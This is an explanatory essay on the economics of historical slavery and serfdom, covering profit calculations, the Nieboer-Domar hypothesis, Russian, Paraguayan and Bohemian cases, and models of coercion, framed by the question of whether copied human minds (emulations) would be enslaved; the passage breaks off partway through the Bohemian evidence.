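# What the economics of historical slavery suggests about the exploitation of copied human minds

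## The question, and how a slaveholder's profit was made up

Slavery is the ownership of one person by another. It is the most complete form of unfree labor, which is work that a person may not leave. Other forms include serfdom, which ties peasants to a lord or an estate, and indenture and debt bondage, which bind workers through a contract or a loan. Economists have asked since the eighteenth century why anyone would own or bind workers instead of hiring them. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that slaves, who appear to cost only their keep, were in the end the most expensive workers of all, and he attributed the survival of slavery partly to the pleasure people take in domineering. An entry on slavery at Econlib, an online library of economics, traces the argument from Smith to the present. In the 1950s economic historians began to answer the question with prices, rents and census returns.

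A few writers have since applied these findings to emulations, a kind of worker that does not yet exist. An emulation is a particular person's mind run as software from a detailed scan of the brain. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls it an "em" and expects that cheap ems would displace humans in most jobs. The saved file of such a mind is a template, and each instance run from it is a copy. If people could make workers this way, would they enslave them?

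The history of human labor is relevant to that question only if an emulation would behave like a human worker. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was gone. It would also presumably resent, bargain and shirk much as the original person did.

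Nobody is close to copying a human mind. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains and built whole-brain models that reproduce some of the fly's known circuit activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

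Copying matters because it lowers the cost of each additional worker. Every human worker needs years of rearing and training, but an employer could train one emulation and copy it. If the training cost a million dollars and the employer ran a million copies, it would add one dollar to the cost of each copy, and the rest would be hardware and electricity. An enslaved emulation could be copied in the same way. In his Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson observed that where the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole slave sector. Slaveholders of the past had to capture, buy or rear each worker individually.

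### The owner's yearly account

What an owner gained from a slave in a year comes to a short sum:

gain = output − upkeep − supervision − expected loss from death and escape − interest on the price

Upkeep is the cost of keeping the worker able to work, which for a person means food, housing and clothing. Output minus upkeep is the surplus, the part an owner can try to take. Supervision cost is what the owner spends on watching, driving and guarding the worker. The expected loss is the chance that the slave dies or escapes within the year, multiplied by the replacement cost, roughly the price of another slave. Interest counts as a cost even when the owner has borrowed nothing, because he could have put the money into railroad shares instead.

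Owning a slave pays only if this gain exceeds the gain from hiring a free worker for the same job. In *The Causes of Slavery*, Evsey Domar (1969) argued that an owner has no reason to free his slaves unless a free worker's extra output is worth more than the difference between a free wage and a slave's subsistence. If a free worker would produce $40 more in a year but cost $60 more, the owner keeps the slave. Someone who has yet to buy a slave must also weigh interest and the risk of loss against that saving.

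Most of these amounts are hard to find in old records. Robert Evans's *The Economics of American Negro Slavery* (1962) uses rents instead. Southern slaveholders often hired slaves out by the year, and the hirer almost always paid for food, clothing, housing, medical care and lost time, so the yearly rent was net of upkeep and supervision. The owner still bore the risk of death or escape, because the rent usually stopped in either case and the hirer owed damages only if he had been negligent or had broken the contract.

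The small example below uses Evans's figures for the Upper South (Virginia and the Carolinas) in 1856–60. The average yearly rent was $142, and he estimated that a prime male field hand cost $1,318. Agents who arranged the hiring charged 6 to 8 percent. Men of forty sold for about 78 percent of the prime price, so an owner who bought at twenty lost about $290 to aging over two decades. The example assumes a death rate of 1.5 in 100 a year and leaves out escape.

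| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rent received | 142 |
| Agent's commission, 7 percent | −10 |
| Expected loss from death | −20 |
| Loss of value with age | −14 |
| Left for the owner, before interest | 98 |

A profit of $98 on $1,318 is a return of about 7.4 percent. If the owner could have earned 6 percent elsewhere, he would have made $79 there, so he came out $19 ahead. If he could have earned 8 percent, he would have done better to buy something else. Evans used death rates by age and a full discount formula, and got 9.5 to 10.3 percent for the late 1850s. The rough calculation here gives a lower return partly because it spreads the loss from aging evenly over the years instead of discounting it.

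The interest charge has caused much confusion. One historian reported that a South Carolina planter, Colonel J. M. Williams, had earned only 2.7 percent on his investment in 1849. Evans found that the calculation had already deducted 7 percent interest on nearly all of Williams's capital, and that the true return was almost 9.7 percent. One can deduct interest as a cost and see whether any profit is left, or leave it out and compare the rate of return with that of other investments. Doing both counts interest twice and makes almost any business look unprofitable.

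### Why the price swallows the profit

A buyer of a slave was buying a stream of future income, and competition among buyers pushed the price towards the present value of that stream. Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after allowing for the interest that money in hand could earn in the meantime. When income and risks stay steady from year to year, the arithmetic reduces to a division:

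price = yearly net income ÷ (interest rate + yearly death rate + yearly loss from aging)

In the example, the rent after commission is $132. Interest at 7.4 percent, deaths at 1.5 percent and aging at 1.1 percent add up to a divisor of 10 percent, which gives a price of $1,320, about the starting price. If cotton slumps and the rent falls to $100, the owner nets $93 and the price drops to $930. Someone who buys at $930 still earns 7.4 percent, but someone who bought at $1,318 has lost nearly $400. Adding a 1 in 100 yearly chance of escape to the original case lowers the price from $1,320 to $1,200.

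So a buyer who pays the market price earns about the normal rate of return, whether slavery is expanding or declining. The large gains and losses go to those who already hold slaves when conditions change, and to those who enslave people for less than their sale price.

In Clegg and Foley's (2019) *A Classical-Marxian Model of Antebellum Slavery*, the price of a slave capitalizes only the *excess* surplus, meaning what an owner could take from a slave beyond what an employer could take from a wage worker. They attribute the excess to owners' power to force slaves to work harder and to keep them at a lower standard of living than laborers who were free to change employers. This fits the simpler account wherever competition gives free workers the full value of what they add, since an employer then makes nothing on a hired worker and all of the slave's surplus is excess. The model also implies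 that the price of a slave would fall towards zero if free workers came to earn only enough to live on, which is why Hanson expects low em wages to remove most of the profit from owning ems.

Lower slave prices can keep slaveholding profitable only up to a point. If a slave's output no longer covers upkeep and supervision, no purchase price is low enough to make owning worthwhile. Rearing slaves from birth can become unprofitable even while adult slaves still earn a return, because a newborn must be worth more than the cost of bringing up the child.

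### Conrad and Meyer's calculation

Two economists, Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, began the modern debate with a paper they gave in 1957 and published in 1958. In *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018), Richard Sutch, who took part in the debate, says they were arguing against the historian Ulrich Phillips, an apologist for slavery. Phillips had claimed in 1905 that the steep rise in slave prices after 1845 had made slaveholding a losing business. Conrad and Meyer replied that high prices alone could not show this, because profit also depended on the income a slave brought in.

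Conrad and Meyer treated the purchase of a slave as a planter's capital investment. In their model, men produced cotton, and women produced both cotton and children, whom the owner could sell or keep as an addition to his wealth. Conrad and Meyer collected slave prices (Phillips's own), cotton and land prices, yields per hand, life expectancy, and the cost of food, clothing, medical care, taxes and overseers. From these they worked out the yearly income over a slave's expected life, then calculated the return on the investment, which is the interest rate at which that income was worth exactly the initial outlay. Because land and prices varied so much, they did this for 12 combinations of circumstances.

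Conrad and Meyer found that the return on enslaved men was 4.5 to 6.5 percent in the typical case, up to 8 percent on somewhat better land, and more than 10 percent on the best Mississippi River soils. For women it was 7 to 8 percent. Other investments of the period paid 6 to 8 percent or less, and they concluded that slavery was about as profitable as the alternatives.

They assumed that a planter spent $7 to $10 a year on provisions for each hand and harvested 3.5 to 4 bales of cotton per hand, but Sutch points out that they gave no evidence that the same plantations did both. A plantation that grew nearly all its own food spent about $3 in cash but took labor away from cotton, while one that bought everything might have spent $25 to $40. Later estimates vary accordingly. Evans got 12.6 to 17 percent for the late 1840s, and Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put the return at 10 percent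 for 1860. Sutch now puts it at 6 to 8 percent for the South as a whole, and Econlib gives 8 to 10 percent. Edward Saraydar estimated the return on field hands at below 1.5 percent, but several other economists checked his work and rejected the result.

The broad conclusion has held up, but Conrad and Meyer themselves remarked that a working market more or less guaranteed profitability, because the price of slaves moves until the return is normal. The numbers do show that planters could treat human beings as a financial asset like any other and that the market priced them as one. They don't show whether slavery would have lasted. To judge that, Evans proposed looking for signs of a declining industry, such as falling demand for slaves, a falling birth rate among them, and falling demand for enslaved women in particular. The numbers also don't measure what planters actually received, since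 anyone who bought in the mid-1840s or later lost the remaining income when the Civil War ended slavery.

### Profitable, efficient, wrong

Coercion is profitable if it makes money for the owner, but it is efficient only if the value of what people produce, minus all the costs of producing it, whoever bears them, is as high as it could be.

Fogel and Engerman claimed in 1974 that slave plantations were 40 percent more efficient than free farms in the North, meaning that they produced more from the same inputs. According to the Econlib entry, coercion did raise cotton output, but this did not make slavery efficient, because gang labor drove people past the pace and hours they would have chosen. Fogel and Engerman's own estimate of the wage that would have persuaded free workers to keep such a pace implies that slaves lost $84 million in 1850. Planters' gains offset only part of this, leaving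 a net loss of $74 million, around a tenth of the South's income.

Hornbeck and Logan (2025) go much further in *One Giant Leap*, which imagines one person moving from slavery to free work. In either sector, employers take on workers until the last one's output equals what that worker costs *them*, so output and private cost cancel out on both sides. The gain from the move is therefore the cost the enslaved person bore minus the cost the owner paid. To use invented figures, if a field hand cost the owner $150 a year, counting upkeep and a yearly share of the price, and would have needed $400 to accept the same life freely, freedom adds $250 a year even though the cotton crop shrinks. Summing over some four million people, Hornbeck and Logan put the gain from emancipation at 4 to 35 percent of national productivity. The range is wide because no market recorded the cost to the enslaved. The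 low end counts only the extra pay that freed people demanded for gang work, and the high end borrows from research on how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death. The low figure seems hard to dispute, but the high one depends on how far one trusts applying that research to slavery.

Whether slavery is profitable does not settle whether it is wrong. Hornbeck and Logan hold that it would have been wrong even if it had been an economic success. Phillips confused the two questions when he used his belief that slavery was unprofitable to present planters as men who carried a burden for the sake of racial peace. An owner of emulations could likewise profit while the copies were harmed in ways the accounts left out. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a copy would feel anything.

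### Conditions that moved the account

Six conditions did most to decide whether binding workers paid:

- Scarce labor. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can hold out for far more than their upkeep, so an owner saves a great deal by not paying them a wage. Domar built his explanation of serfdom on this.
- The cost of replacement, which governs how much an owner loses when a worker dies, and so whether he has any financial reason to keep workers alive and healthy.
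- How easily an owner can measure work. An overseer can weigh a basket of cotton at dusk. He has more trouble telling whether a clerk or a physician is doing his best.
- Escape. A worker who can run needs guards, or a reason to stay, and either one comes out of the surplus.
- The route into bondage: capture, birth, debt, a signed contract, or a parent's sale of a child. The route determines who collects the price of the worker and whether the bondage has an end date.
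- The effect on invention, since an owner with cheap forced labor may see little point in paying for a machine, and a slave who thinks of a better method may see little point in mentioning it.

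## How scarce labor led to serfdom in Russia

In 1500 Russian peasants could leave one landlord for another, though only during two weeks in late autumn. By 1650 they could not leave at all, and neither could their children. In Western Europe, by contrast, most peasants were serfs in 1100 and hardly any were in 1500. Russia is the best-known case of bondage growing out of a shortage of workers, the condition that cheap copying of minds would most obviously end.

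### Soldiers who lived off peasants

Domar took the story from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Until the middle of the fifteenth century, Moscow was a vassal of the Tatars and fought few foreign wars. It was also the safest place in the region, so people crowded in, and landowners could live on rents from peasants who were free to leave. Then Moscow broke away from the Tatars, officially in 1480, and acquired powerful enemies. It was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595, and it fought the Crimean Tatars in the south almost constantly. Ivan the Terrible reportedly fielded more than 300,000 men in one of these wars. Taxes could not pay for so many soldiers, so the state gave them estates in return for military service. These soldiers, called servitors, were supposed to feed and arm themselves from the work of the peasants on their land.

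The same wars drew those peasants away. From 1552 Moscow conquered the Volga valley, which had better soil, and many people left the center to escape taxes, Ivan's terror and Crimean raids. Servitors also lost peasants to magnates and monasteries, which could offer loans, protection and often lighter dues. The magnates therefore favored free movement, while the servitors wanted the government to stop it.

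The government restricted peasants' movement in stages. The law code of 1497 let them change landlords only in the week before and the week after St George's Day, in late November. In 1581 the state suspended even this right as an emergency measure. It renewed the ban every year until 1592, when, according to EBSCO's *Codification of Russian Serfdom*, it prohibited all peasant movement until further notice. A 1597 decree, described in the Presidential Library's *Tsar Fedor Ivanovich issues a decree on "Fixed years"*, allowed landlords to reclaim only peasants who had fled within the past five years. Servitors petitioned against the time limit for decades. After riots in Moscow in 1648 the government gave in, and the law code of 1649 ordered the return of runaways however long ago they had fled.

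Domar mentions other pressures toward serfdom. Migration disrupted tax collection, and because each village owed its taxes jointly, the peasants who stayed had to pay for those who left. The magnates, who had defended free movement, lost much of their power under Ivan and in the civil war and invasions of 1598–1613. Kliuchevsky thought debt to the landlords did most to hold peasants in place. Domar finds this puzzling, since a government has little reason to forbid people to leave if their debts already prevent them.

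### Domar's model, step by step

The model begins with a country where equally good land is available everywhere. In an invented example, a peasant family can grow 20 sacks of rye a year on any plot, after setting aside seed, and needs 8 sacks to live. Because each additional family also grows 20 sacks, the average product of labor (total output divided by the number of families) and the marginal product (the output one more family adds) are both 20 sacks.

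Suppose a man with a large estate wants to live without working. If he offers a family 15 sacks to farm for him, it will refuse, because it can grow 20 on a plot of its own. If he offers 20, he has nothing left. For the same reason, nobody will pay him rent. The government could tax the peasants to pay its soldiers, but no one could live just by owning land.

Next the government gives all the land to the servitors. Peasants must work for one of them, but they can choose which. A servitor who demands 5 sacks in rent loses his tenants to a neighbor who demands 4. Every estate has more land than people to farm it, so the servitors keep lowering the rent until it is close to zero. They own all the land but gain almost nothing from it. Domar thought this was roughly Russia's position just before the peasants became serfs.

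Finally, the government forbids peasants to leave their lords. This removes a family's outside option, which is what it could expect if it left. The lord no longer has to match anyone's offer and can take everything the family produces above subsistence.

| Arrangement | Sacks each family keeps | Sacks the lord gets from ten families |
|---|---|---|
| Land open to all | 20 | 0 |
| Servitors own the land, peasants may move | nearly 20 | close to 0 |
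| Servitors own the land, peasants may not move | 8 | 120 |

The lord already owned the land, so his 120 sacks come from the peasants' lost freedom to move. Domar noticed this in how Russians measured wealth. In early nineteenth-century novels, a landowner's standing depends on how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owns, and the novelists seldom mention his acreage.

The lord's 12 sacks per family are an upper limit, because custom and the fear that serfs would run away restrained lords. But Domar pointed out that Russian serfs survived, and even increased in number, while working for themselves half the time or less (in the example, a family grows its 8 sacks in two-fifths of its working time). He inferred that labor must have been quite productive despite poor tools, simply because there was so much land.

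In reality land varies in quality, and a farm needs seed, animals and buildings, so some landowners could profit even with free workers. An owner whose soil yields 24 sacks per family, for example, could pay the usual 20 and keep 4. But as long as land was cheap and a farm cost little to start, a good worker could save or borrow enough to leave and farm for himself. Domar concluded that economic forces alone could not have supported a landowning class as large as Moscow needed.

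### Any two, but never all three

In Domar's model, any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few people there lived on rents. Much of Western Europe around 1300 had landowners and increasingly free peasants, but it had run short of land. Russia after 1649 had plenty of land and a landowning class, and its peasants were serfs.

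Domar's model does not explain which pair a country ends up with, because it takes government action as given. He defined government broadly, as any body that can keep some order and use force, such as a king, an assembly of landowners or a single magnate.

Domar admitted that free land is neither sufficient nor necessary for serfdom, which weakened his theory a good deal. Unless a government intervenes, free land produces free farmers, as it did in the American North. Serfdom can also arise where every acre already has an owner, because a lord gains from binding any family that produces clearly more than it eats. It reached Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when free land was no longer available. A fall in population has two opposite effects, since the survivors can demand better terms while the lords have more to gain by binding them. Domar could not tell from the model which effect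 would be stronger, and he turned to politics to explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death.

The difference between the American South and North also troubled him. He thought empty, fertile land in a warm climate was enough to explain why Southerners imported slaves, but the North had empty land too. He suggested that Southern slaves could do field work almost all year, while Northern farms needed them for only a few months. He doubted that this was the full explanation, since slaves in the South also grew food and worked at crafts. He wanted someone to repeat Conrad and Meyer's profit calculation for a Northern farm.

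Domar did not claim to have invented the hypothesis. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had argued in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900) that slavery and serfdom are characteristic of societies with "open resources", where anyone can make a living from unclaimed land. He tested the claim against a large body of anthropological evidence. Nieboer credited the Italian economist Achille Loria and Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English writer on colonization. Economists now usually call the idea the Nieboer-Domar hypothesis.

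Domar thought Nieboer defined free land too much in legal terms and too little in economic ones. Domar's model depends on whether a worker can earn a good living on the land, which legal title does not settle. He also thought Nieboer went too far in treating free resources as both necessary and sufficient for bondage, because serfdom can outlast the free land that gave rise to it and Nieboer had ignored the role of government.

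### Testing the hypothesis in Russia

Some historians doubt that labor scarcity explains even the Russian case. Stanziani, in *The Institutions of Serfdom*, writes that no empirical evidence confirms that peasant debt and low population led to serfdom. He adds that most nobles opposed territorial expansion because they thought it reduced the supply of workers. But landlords in Domar's model would also oppose expansion, since new land raises what their peasants can earn elsewhere.

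The most detailed test is *All Along the Watchtower* (Matranga and Natkhov, 2019), which uses a household census of 1678 to compare 131 districts. Some of them lay on the Tula line, a barrier of felled trees, ditches and watchtowers that the state had built against slave raids from Crimea. The raiders took up to 200,000 people from Russia in the first half of the seventeenth century alone. Peasants on private landlords' estates were heavily concentrated along the line. On a common scale, being on the line had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.18 for potential crop yield. Peasants who belonged to the church or the tsar were not concentrated there.

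To check whether some unmeasured feature of these districts was responsible, Matranga and Natkhov also used the soil and the easiest routes for horsemen to predict where the line should run. The result held, but the prediction was rather weak. Its F-statistic, which measures how well the predicted position tracks the real one, was 8.4, and economists usually want at least 10.

In their 2025 article, Matranga and Natkhov argue that politics mattered more than the ratio of land to labor. The state had chosen the land along the line for defense, so it was often poor for farming. The soldiers who held it could not farm while on duty or outbid other landlords for peasants. They sent the government collective petitions until it bound the peasants to the land. This explains better than Domar did why the government acted. But the soldiers had the same problem as the landlords in his model, who cannot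 attract workers while workers are free to choose, and Domar also traced Russian serfdom to both scarce labor and a government that needed soldiers. The census also dates from a generation after the law of 1649. It shows who depended most on serfs, which is only indirect evidence of who got the law passed.

### What landlords lose by enslaving farmers

Domar's basic model ignores any difference between what bound and free peasants produce. Conning (2004), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, turned Domar's hypothesis into a general-equilibrium model, which determines wages, rents and farm sizes together. Conning and Kevane (2005), in *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, gave a numerical example in which 100 units of land and 100 units of labor produce 100 units of output. Two landlords own 80 percent of the land, and 80 peasant households own the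 rest. Farming also takes skill, which nobody can buy or sell.

When markets are free, each landlord earns 19 units, of which 18 are rent. Suppose conquest doubles the amount of land and the owners of the new land rent it out at the market rate. In the model, wages then rise by 37 percent and each landlord's rent falls from 18 units to about 12. Landlords lose income as land becomes abundant, as in Domar's model, but not all of it.

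Landlords could respond by enslaving half the peasants and paying them only subsistence. But an owner who can force a slave to dig cannot force him to use his judgment about soil and weather. Enslavement therefore leaves fewer skilled farmers competing to rent land, so rents fall further. Conning and Kevane point out that neither Domar nor Nieboer seems to have considered this cost. With Conning and Kevane's numbers, slavery earns landlords more only if there are more than about 1.25 units of land per unit of labor, even before the cost of coercion.

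Serfdom lets landlords keep the peasants' skill in use. Suppose the two landlords divide the peasants between them and offer each household a plot in return for rent and labor service, provided it works for no one else. A peasant who refuses has only his own small patch to live on. Total output stays at 100, because everyone still farms as well as before, but the peasants' share falls from 62 to about 47. The agreement is fragile, because either landlord can profit by luring away the other's tenants with slightly better terms. In Conning and Kevane's account, Russian law solved this problem by forbidding tenants to move. Two landlords might keep such an agreement on their own, but Russia's servitors needed the tsar to enforce it, especially against magnates who gained from breaking it.

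### Adding the guards

*The Roads To and From Serfdom* (Lagerlöf 2002) includes the cost of supervising slaves, who need guards who eat but grow nothing. If each slave needs γ guards and everyone eats an amount c, keeping a slave takes (1 + γ)c of food. The model represents the government as a king who chooses equal sharing, slavery, or free labor on land that the rulers own, whichever is most profitable for the ruling class.

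An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on population. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and workers, there are 10,000 units of land, each person needs one unit of food, and one guard can watch four slaves. With this formula, competition among employers gives free workers half of the output and the landowner the other half.

| People | Owner's gain with slaves | Owner's gain with free workers |
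|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,828 − 1,000 = 1,828 | half of 3,162 = 1,581 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 − 2,000 = 2,000 | half of 4,472 = 2,236 |

With 1,000 people, slavery pays the owner better even though it produces less, because 200 people stand guard instead of farming. With 2,000 people, the free wage has fallen so far that guards cost the owner more than he saves on wages. In a very small or very unproductive society, there is too little surplus to feed guards, and Lagerlöf's rulers do best by sharing equally. He therefore expects slavery at middling population densities, which agrees with anthropological data showing it to be most common among peoples who farmed without plows but had metal tools. *Does Land Abundance Explain African Institutions?* (Fenske 2009) finds a similar pattern in Africa before colonial rule. Slavery occurred where the land was best for farming and the population densest,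 the opposite of what a simple reading of Nieboer would predict.

Lagerlöf's evidence on the move from slavery to free labor is weaker. Nineteenth-century American states with longer winters and denser populations had proportionally fewer slaves, but the effect of density was only borderline significant. Many Northern states had also abolished slavery by law, which may explain part of the apparent effects of climate and density. Comparisons across Portuguese provinces and across the Atlantic slave trade point in the same direction but are not statistically significant.

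### Slavery and free farmers in Paraguay

Paraguay under Spanish rule had scarce labor and plentiful land, the conditions Domar's hypothesis requires. *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights* (Pastore 1990) tested the hypothesis there, with mixed results.

The first Spaniards in Paraguay allied themselves with Guaraní-speaking peoples and divided war captives with them as slaves. Once the Spaniards realized they could not reach Peru by that route, they raided friendly villages as well, mainly for women, who were the skilled cultivators. The colonial government tried to stop this, partly because slavery, flight and disease were destroying the population. In 1556 the governor introduced the encomienda, a royal grant of Indian labor to a Spaniard, who was supposed to protect and convert the people in his charge and help defend the colony. The governor distributed 27,000 adult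 men in this way. Most of them had to live in designated towns and took turns working for their grant holder, usually for two months at a time. The population went on falling. Mestizos, people of mixed Spanish and Indian descent, were legally exempt, and many became free peasants on family farms.

Pastore argued against Domar on several points. Slavery arose without the government, although serfdom required it. Bound workers, landowners who did not work and free peasants all existed at the same time. The encomienda ended in 1812, when labor was scarce and wages were rising, although under Domar's model bondage should fade when workers become plentiful.

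Pastore explains the sequence through property rights. The crown claimed the Indians' labor but did not enforce its claim, so each settler took as much as he could before others did, like fishing fleets in an open sea. The encomienda was meant to ration access to this labor and share the proceeds before the supply ran out. It worked badly because settlers who held workers on temporary grants had little reason to preserve them. In the Jesuit missions, where the crown kept settlers out and exempted the Indians from the encomienda, the population grew rapidly.

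Domar can partly answer the charge about government, since his definition would probably cover a band of armed settlers. The free peasants are a harder problem, but his rule still holds if it applies to each group of workers separately. For most of the period the landowners lived off Indians whom the law had bound, and they got little from the mestizos, who could always find land of their own. By the early nineteenth century the free peasants were the great majority, and few of them held encomiendas. Pastore thinks this is why the system did not outlast Spanish rule.

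## Labor scarcity after plague in England, Bohemia and the Baltic

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed so many people that farms stood empty. By Domar's reasoning, lords had more to gain than before from binding the survivors, yet English serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, where workers were also scarce, lords later demanded more labor from their peasants and restricted their movement more tightly, which historians call the second serfdom.

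The medieval historian Michael Postan explained the English case by what a serf could do if he left his lord. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries England's population grew until a serf who left had nowhere better to go, so lords could demand more work. After the plague, a serf could take over a vacant farm or find work in a town. Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas extended this explanation to western Europe in the early 1970s. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, summarize Postan's argument and the dispute that followed.

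In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner objected that the plague had raised the amount of land per worker across Europe, yet serfdom declined in some countries and grew harsher in others. He concluded that struggles between lords and peasants, not the supply of labor, had decided the outcome. Most historians came to agree that labor supply explained little, but they disagreed about the main cause and came to explain each country separately.

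Brenner's comparison shows that scarcity alone does not determine whether peasants end up free. But scarcity could still matter a great deal if the two opposite effects Domar noticed varied in strength from place to place.

### A wage, a punishment and a threat

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which this happens. It starts with one employer, here a lord, and one worker. The job either succeeds, yielding output worth Px (the price P times the quantity x), or fails and yields nothing. The worker's effort, a, is the probability of success. The worker's cost of effort, c(a), rises steeply as a approaches 1. The lord can see whether the job succeeded but not how hard the worker tried.

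The lord offers a wage w for success and threatens a punishment p for failure. He also chooses an amount of coercion, g, at a cost of ηχ(g). Acemoglu and Wolitzky call g "guns", but it also stands for guards, confiscated identity papers, sympathetic courts and political connections. A worker who rejects the lord's terms gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the outside option, such as a job in town, and g is the harm the lord can do before the worker gets away. The parameter η measures how expensive coercion is and depends mainly on law, institutions and technology. A worker who accepts never suffers g, but the lord has to pay for it in advance to make the threat believable.

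The worker chooses how hard to try. A little more effort makes the wage more likely and the punishment less likely, so it is worth w + p to the worker. It costs c′(a), the extra cost of a little more effort. The worker therefore stops where

w + p = c′(a)

The lord must also make accepting at least as good as refusing, and he has no reason to offer more than that:

aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) = ū − g

Replacing p with c′(a) − w and solving for the wage gives

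w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

Each additional unit of coercion takes one unit off the success wage. The lord pays that wage only when the job succeeds, so an extra unit of g saves him a on average. It costs him ηχ′(g). He adds coercion until the saving and the cost are equal:

a = ηχ′(g)

So effort and coercion rise together. A lord who gets hard work out of his serfs has to reward them often, so he gains the most from using coercion to make each reward smaller.

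### A worked example

Suppose c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a and χ(g) = g²/2. Then c′(a) = a/(1 − a) and χ′(g) = g, so the lord sets coercion at a/η, and the success wage simplifies to −ln(1 − a) + ū − g. He raises effort until the value of success equals the increase in his expected wage bill:

Px = −ln(1 − a) + a/(1 − a) + ū − g

Let Px = 1.643, ū = 0.2 and η = 2. An effort of 0.5 implies coercion of g = 0.25, and the right-hand side is then 0.693 + 1 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 1.643, as required. The wage is 0.693 + 0.2 − 0.25 ≈ 0.64, and the punishment is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The worker is equally likely to receive the wage or the punishment, and the disutility of effort is 0.19, so the expected utility of the job is −0.05. Refusing gives the same utility, ū − g = 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05.

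| Case | Effort | Coercion | Wage for success | Punishment for failure | Worker's expected payoff | Lord's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion possible, ū = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| η = 2, ū = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cheaper coercion: η = 1, ū = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.76 | −0.35 | 0.51 |
| Better outside option: η = 2, ū = 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

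When the cost of coercion halves, the lord uses more than twice as much of it, and the worker works harder for about a third less pay.

In the last row, a lord hires fewer guards, not more, when his serfs could do better elsewhere. He has to pay them more for any given level of effort, so he settles for less effort. The job then succeeds less often, so he pays the wage less often and coercion saves him less.

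Compared with no coercion, easy coercion (η = 1) raises the lord's payoff by 0.13 and lowers the worker's by 0.55. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the sum of the two payoffs in their model. Decent pay doesn't show that slaves were well off, because an owner who demands a lot of effort may reward slaves often and still leave them worse off than free laborers.

In the model, a serf does worse under a more productive lord, because that lord gains more from the serf's effort and so coerces more. If owners can trade slaves, the most productive owners buy them, and the average slave's life gets worse as long as the price of output stays the same. Workers gain by learning skills that are useful elsewhere and neglecting those useful only to their present master, which may be one reason coercion suited heavy labor better than careful work.

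These results assume that lords do not compete for workers and cannot observe effort directly. If a lord could observe and dictate effort, he would demand the same effort whatever the worker's outside option, and the amount of coercion would no longer respond to prices or outside options.

### How scarcity changes the lord's choice

Suppose a plague kills a third of the workers. Less grain is grown, so its price rises. A successful harvest is now worth more to the lord, and he uses more coercion to get more effort from his serfs. Domar's idea is similar, though in his model the lord gained from holding down the wage, and here he also gains from higher prices. But free employers are short of workers too, so wages in the towns rise. The serf then has a better alternative to working for the lord, and the lord coerces less, as Postan argued.

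The effort the lord demands and the coercion he uses depend only on the gap between Px and ū. If the plague adds 0.1 to both in the example, effort and coercion stay the same and only the success wage changes, rising from 0.64 to 0.74. Scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of the lord's output more than the outside option, and reduces coercion if it raises the outside option more. The same plague could therefore weaken serfdom in one country and strengthen it in another.

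The outside option also depends on what the other lords are doing, because a runaway may end up with one of them. If γ is the probability of that, ũ is the wage outside the coercive sector and G is the average amount of coercion, then

ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]G

If half of all runaways fall into the hands of another coercive lord, the outside option is the free wage minus G. If nine in ten do, it is the free wage minus nine times G, because a typical runaway passes through many lords before escaping. When lords in general become harsher, the outside option gets worse, so each lord can be harsher too.

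Scarcity can also discourage coercion, because a lord who pays for guards before he knows whether he will have any workers may waste the money. If he has a one-in-two chance of getting a worker, each unit of useful coercion costs him, on average, twice as much as it would if he were sure of getting one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in this version of the model, with prices and outside options held fixed, scarcer labor always reduces coercion.

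Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply the model to Brenner's puzzle cautiously. In western Europe, the Black Death may have greatly improved workers' outside options. In the east, population fell while western Europe was buying a lot of eastern grain and towns were few and weak. The demand for grain and the weakness of the towns would both have widened the gap between what a serf produced for his lord and what he could expect elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this explanation plausible, but they did not measure grain prices or town wages to check it.

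### Labor dues in 11,349 Bohemian villages

Klein and Ogilvie tested the effect of labor scarcity within a single country, Bohemia (now part of the Czech Republic), where every lord had the same legal powers. They used a tax register of 1757 that listed the land, households and labor dues of almost every village. The 11,349 villages with information on dues had an average of 13 or 14 households and about 9 hectares of land per household. The average village owed its lord 27 days of human labor a week, or roughly two days per household. About 16 percent of villages owed no labor, though their inhabitants were still serfs.

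Klein and Ogilvie first estimated how likely a village was to owe any labor, and then how much it owed if it did. They controlled for village size, location, the type of lord and nearby towns, and used estate averages to account for differences in how lords ran their land. Among the three-quarters of villages with less than about 12 hectares per household, those with 10 percent more land per household owed 2 to 3.4 percent more labor days. The effect shrank as land per household increased, and disappeared in the 1.3 percent of villages with more than about 30 hectares per household. Klein and Ogilvie think the few people in these villages needed most of their time to feed themselves, so a lord could not extract much more labor.

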